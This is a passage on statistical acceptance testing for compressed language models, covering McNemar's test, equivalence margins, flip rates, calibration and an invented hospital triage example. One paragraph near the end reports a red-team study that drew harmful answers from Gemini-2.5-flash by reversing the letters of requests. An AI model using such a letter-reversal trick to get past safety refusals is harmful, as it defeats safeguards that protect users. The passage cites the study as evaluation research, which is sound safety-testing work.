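### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

A team that compresses its own model has the weights of both versions and can test much more. It usually starts with accuracy, and often accepts the new model if the difference isn't statistically significant. But a real difference may not reach significance if the test set has too few items.

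Suppose both models answer the same 1,000 items, and 100 answers flip. If the gains and losses are about equal, the standard error of the accuracy difference is

√flips / items = √100 / 1,000 = 0.01

or one percentage point. Even if the two scores are identical, with 50 gains and 50 losses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about two points worse to two points better.

The usual significance test for such data is McNemar's test, which *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends for optimized language models. It ignores the items on which both models are right or both are wrong. If the models are equally accurate, each flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain. With 58 losses and 42 gains, the two-sided p-value is 0.13, which means that 100 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 13% of the time. The difference is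 not significant, but the compressed model's score is 1.6 points lower and the true loss could be as large as 3.6 points.

On larger test sets, McNemar's test can detect small losses in accuracy. Kübler and colleagues ran versions of Llama-3.1 8B on about 25,000 questions. Storing some of the model's intermediate values at 8 bits lowered its accuracy by 0.79 points, with a p-value of 0.00002. Another 8-bit version had almost as many flips (8.7% against 9.0%) but no loss of accuracy.

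They conclude that flips alone are a poor sign of a worse model. They also found that 1.3% of answers flipped when they reran the original, and 2.4% to 2.8% when they changed the hardware or software in ways that should make no difference. Flip rates in compression studies therefore include some changes that compression didn't cause. But a team that needs the same decisions as before still has to count flips.

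### Testing against a margin

Equivalence testing assumes that the two models differ by at least some margin, and accepts the new model only if the data rule this out. The team calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks that the whole interval lies within the margin. The interval is 90% because this check amounts to two separate tests at the 5% level, one in each direction. If only a drop in performance matters, the team checks only the lower end of the interval, which is called a non-inferiority test.

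In the example with equal scores and 100 flips, the 90% interval is about 1.6 points either way, so the compressed model passes with a two-point margin but not with a one-point margin. With a one-point margin and the same 10% flip rate, the test needs more than 2,700 items for the model to pass, even if the scores are identical. It needs about 8,600 items to give an 80% chance of passing when the models really are equally accurate.

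An equivalence test removes the incentive to test a compressed model on a smaller sample, because a smaller sample makes the model less likely to be accepted, whereas with a significance test it makes acceptance more likely.

The team has to choose the margin before it sees the results, or it could pick one that the model happens to meet. The choice depends on how much harm mistakes would do. For a service that answers a million questions a year, a drop of one percentage point in accuracy means 10,000 more wrong answers.

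### A worked acceptance test

All the numbers in this example are invented. A hospital uses a model to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. Staff review the model's decision unless its confidence is at least 0.95. The hospital wants to switch to a 4-bit version and compares the two models on 5,000 labelled messages that it didn't use for training, compression or tuning. It sets all the limits in advance and requires the whole 90% interval to stay within each one:

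| Check | Original | Compressed | Change or value, with 90% interval | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 90.8% | −0.2 points (−0.7 to +0.3) | loss below 1 point | pass |
| Same answer as the original | – | 95.0% | 95.0% (94.5% to 95.5%) | above 94% | pass |
| Average difference in the probability of "urgent" | – | 0.030 | 0.030 (0.029 to 0.031) | below 0.05 | pass |
| ECE | 0.013 | 0.035 | +0.022 (0.017 to 0.027) | rise below 0.01 | fail |
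| Overlap with the original's top five words (SHAP) | 0.84 on rerunning | 0.80 | −0.04 (−0.06 to −0.02) | fall below 0.10 | pass |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.31 | 0.30 | −0.01 (−0.03 to +0.01) | fall below 0.05 | pass |

The compressed model gets 130 messages wrong that the original got right, and 120 right that the original got wrong. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.57, but the model passes because the interval for the change in accuracy excludes a loss of a full point. If the test used 1,000 messages and the rates of lost and gained answers stayed the same, the interval would extend to −1.4 points and the model would fail.

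**Agreement and output distance.** With two options, every changed answer is a flip, so 250 flips mean 95% agreement. The measure in the third row also detects changes in probability that leave the answer the same. For a model that writes text, the hospital could use the two-sample distance instead. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is a poor substitute because *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) found that it did not reliably reveal losses on particular tasks in compressed financial models.

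**Attributions.** The new model's Jaccard score is 0.80, against a baseline of 0.84, the average for two SHAP runs on the original. To decide how large a drop to allow, the hospital retrained the original a few times. The retrained copies scored 0.66, 0.18 lower than the reruns, and the hospital allowed a little over half of that drop.

To test faithfulness, the hospital rescales the compressed model's scores so that both models have the same average confidence, then measures comprehensiveness on each model's own explanations.

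**Calibration.** The rise in ECE is serious here because no one would review messages given a confidence of at least 0.95. The original model gave 3,000 messages that much confidence and got 60 of them wrong. The compressed model gives 3,600 messages that much confidence and gets 144 wrong. Unreviewed mistakes therefore more than doubled, although total mistakes rose only from 450 to 460.

The hospital could try temperature scaling or raise the threshold, then repeat the test. The second test should use new messages, because the hospital would have chosen the repair after seeing how the model did on the old ones.

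Requiring a pass on every check also makes the hospital more likely to reject a good model. If a good model has a 95% chance of passing each of six independent checks, it has a 74% chance of passing all six. The hospital can use a larger test set to narrow the intervals, or leave out checks that are irrelevant to how it uses the model.

### Which checks matter for which use

If people act only on answers above a confidence threshold, the most important figures are how many answers exceed it and how many of those are wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) can stay low while errors above the threshold increase. If the team can set a new threshold for the compressed model, the model only needs to give enough reliable answers above it. Similarity between the two models' attributions matters only if someone also uses the explanations.

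If users will see explanations, the new model's explanations have to be faithful. They need to resemble the original model's explanations mainly if users have learned to work with those, for example if loan officers know which reasons usually call for a second look. User ratings can't replace a faithfulness test, and self-explanations need their own test, such as the biasing-features test.

Chauvin and colleagues note that regulators check a model at the start and then assume the API will keep serving it. Whether their findings still hold for a compressed version depends on what they examined. If an auditor measured error rates for different groups of people, the team needs to count gains and losses within each group, because losses in a small group may not show in the total. If the auditor approved the model's grounds for refusing loans, the team should compare the two models' attributions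 and also test the decisions directly, for example by changing only the applicant's name.

Safety tests need repeating too. Zhang and colleagues tried to get harmful answers from Gemini-2.5-flash with a method that reverses the letters of a request. The official service scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while three shadow APIs selling the same model scored about 0.67. Anyone who had tested only a shadow API would have underestimated the risk from the official model.

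For most audits, the simplest safe course is to repeat the original audit on the compressed model. High agreement on a general benchmark is a poor substitute, because the auditor may have chosen inputs the benchmark doesn't contain.
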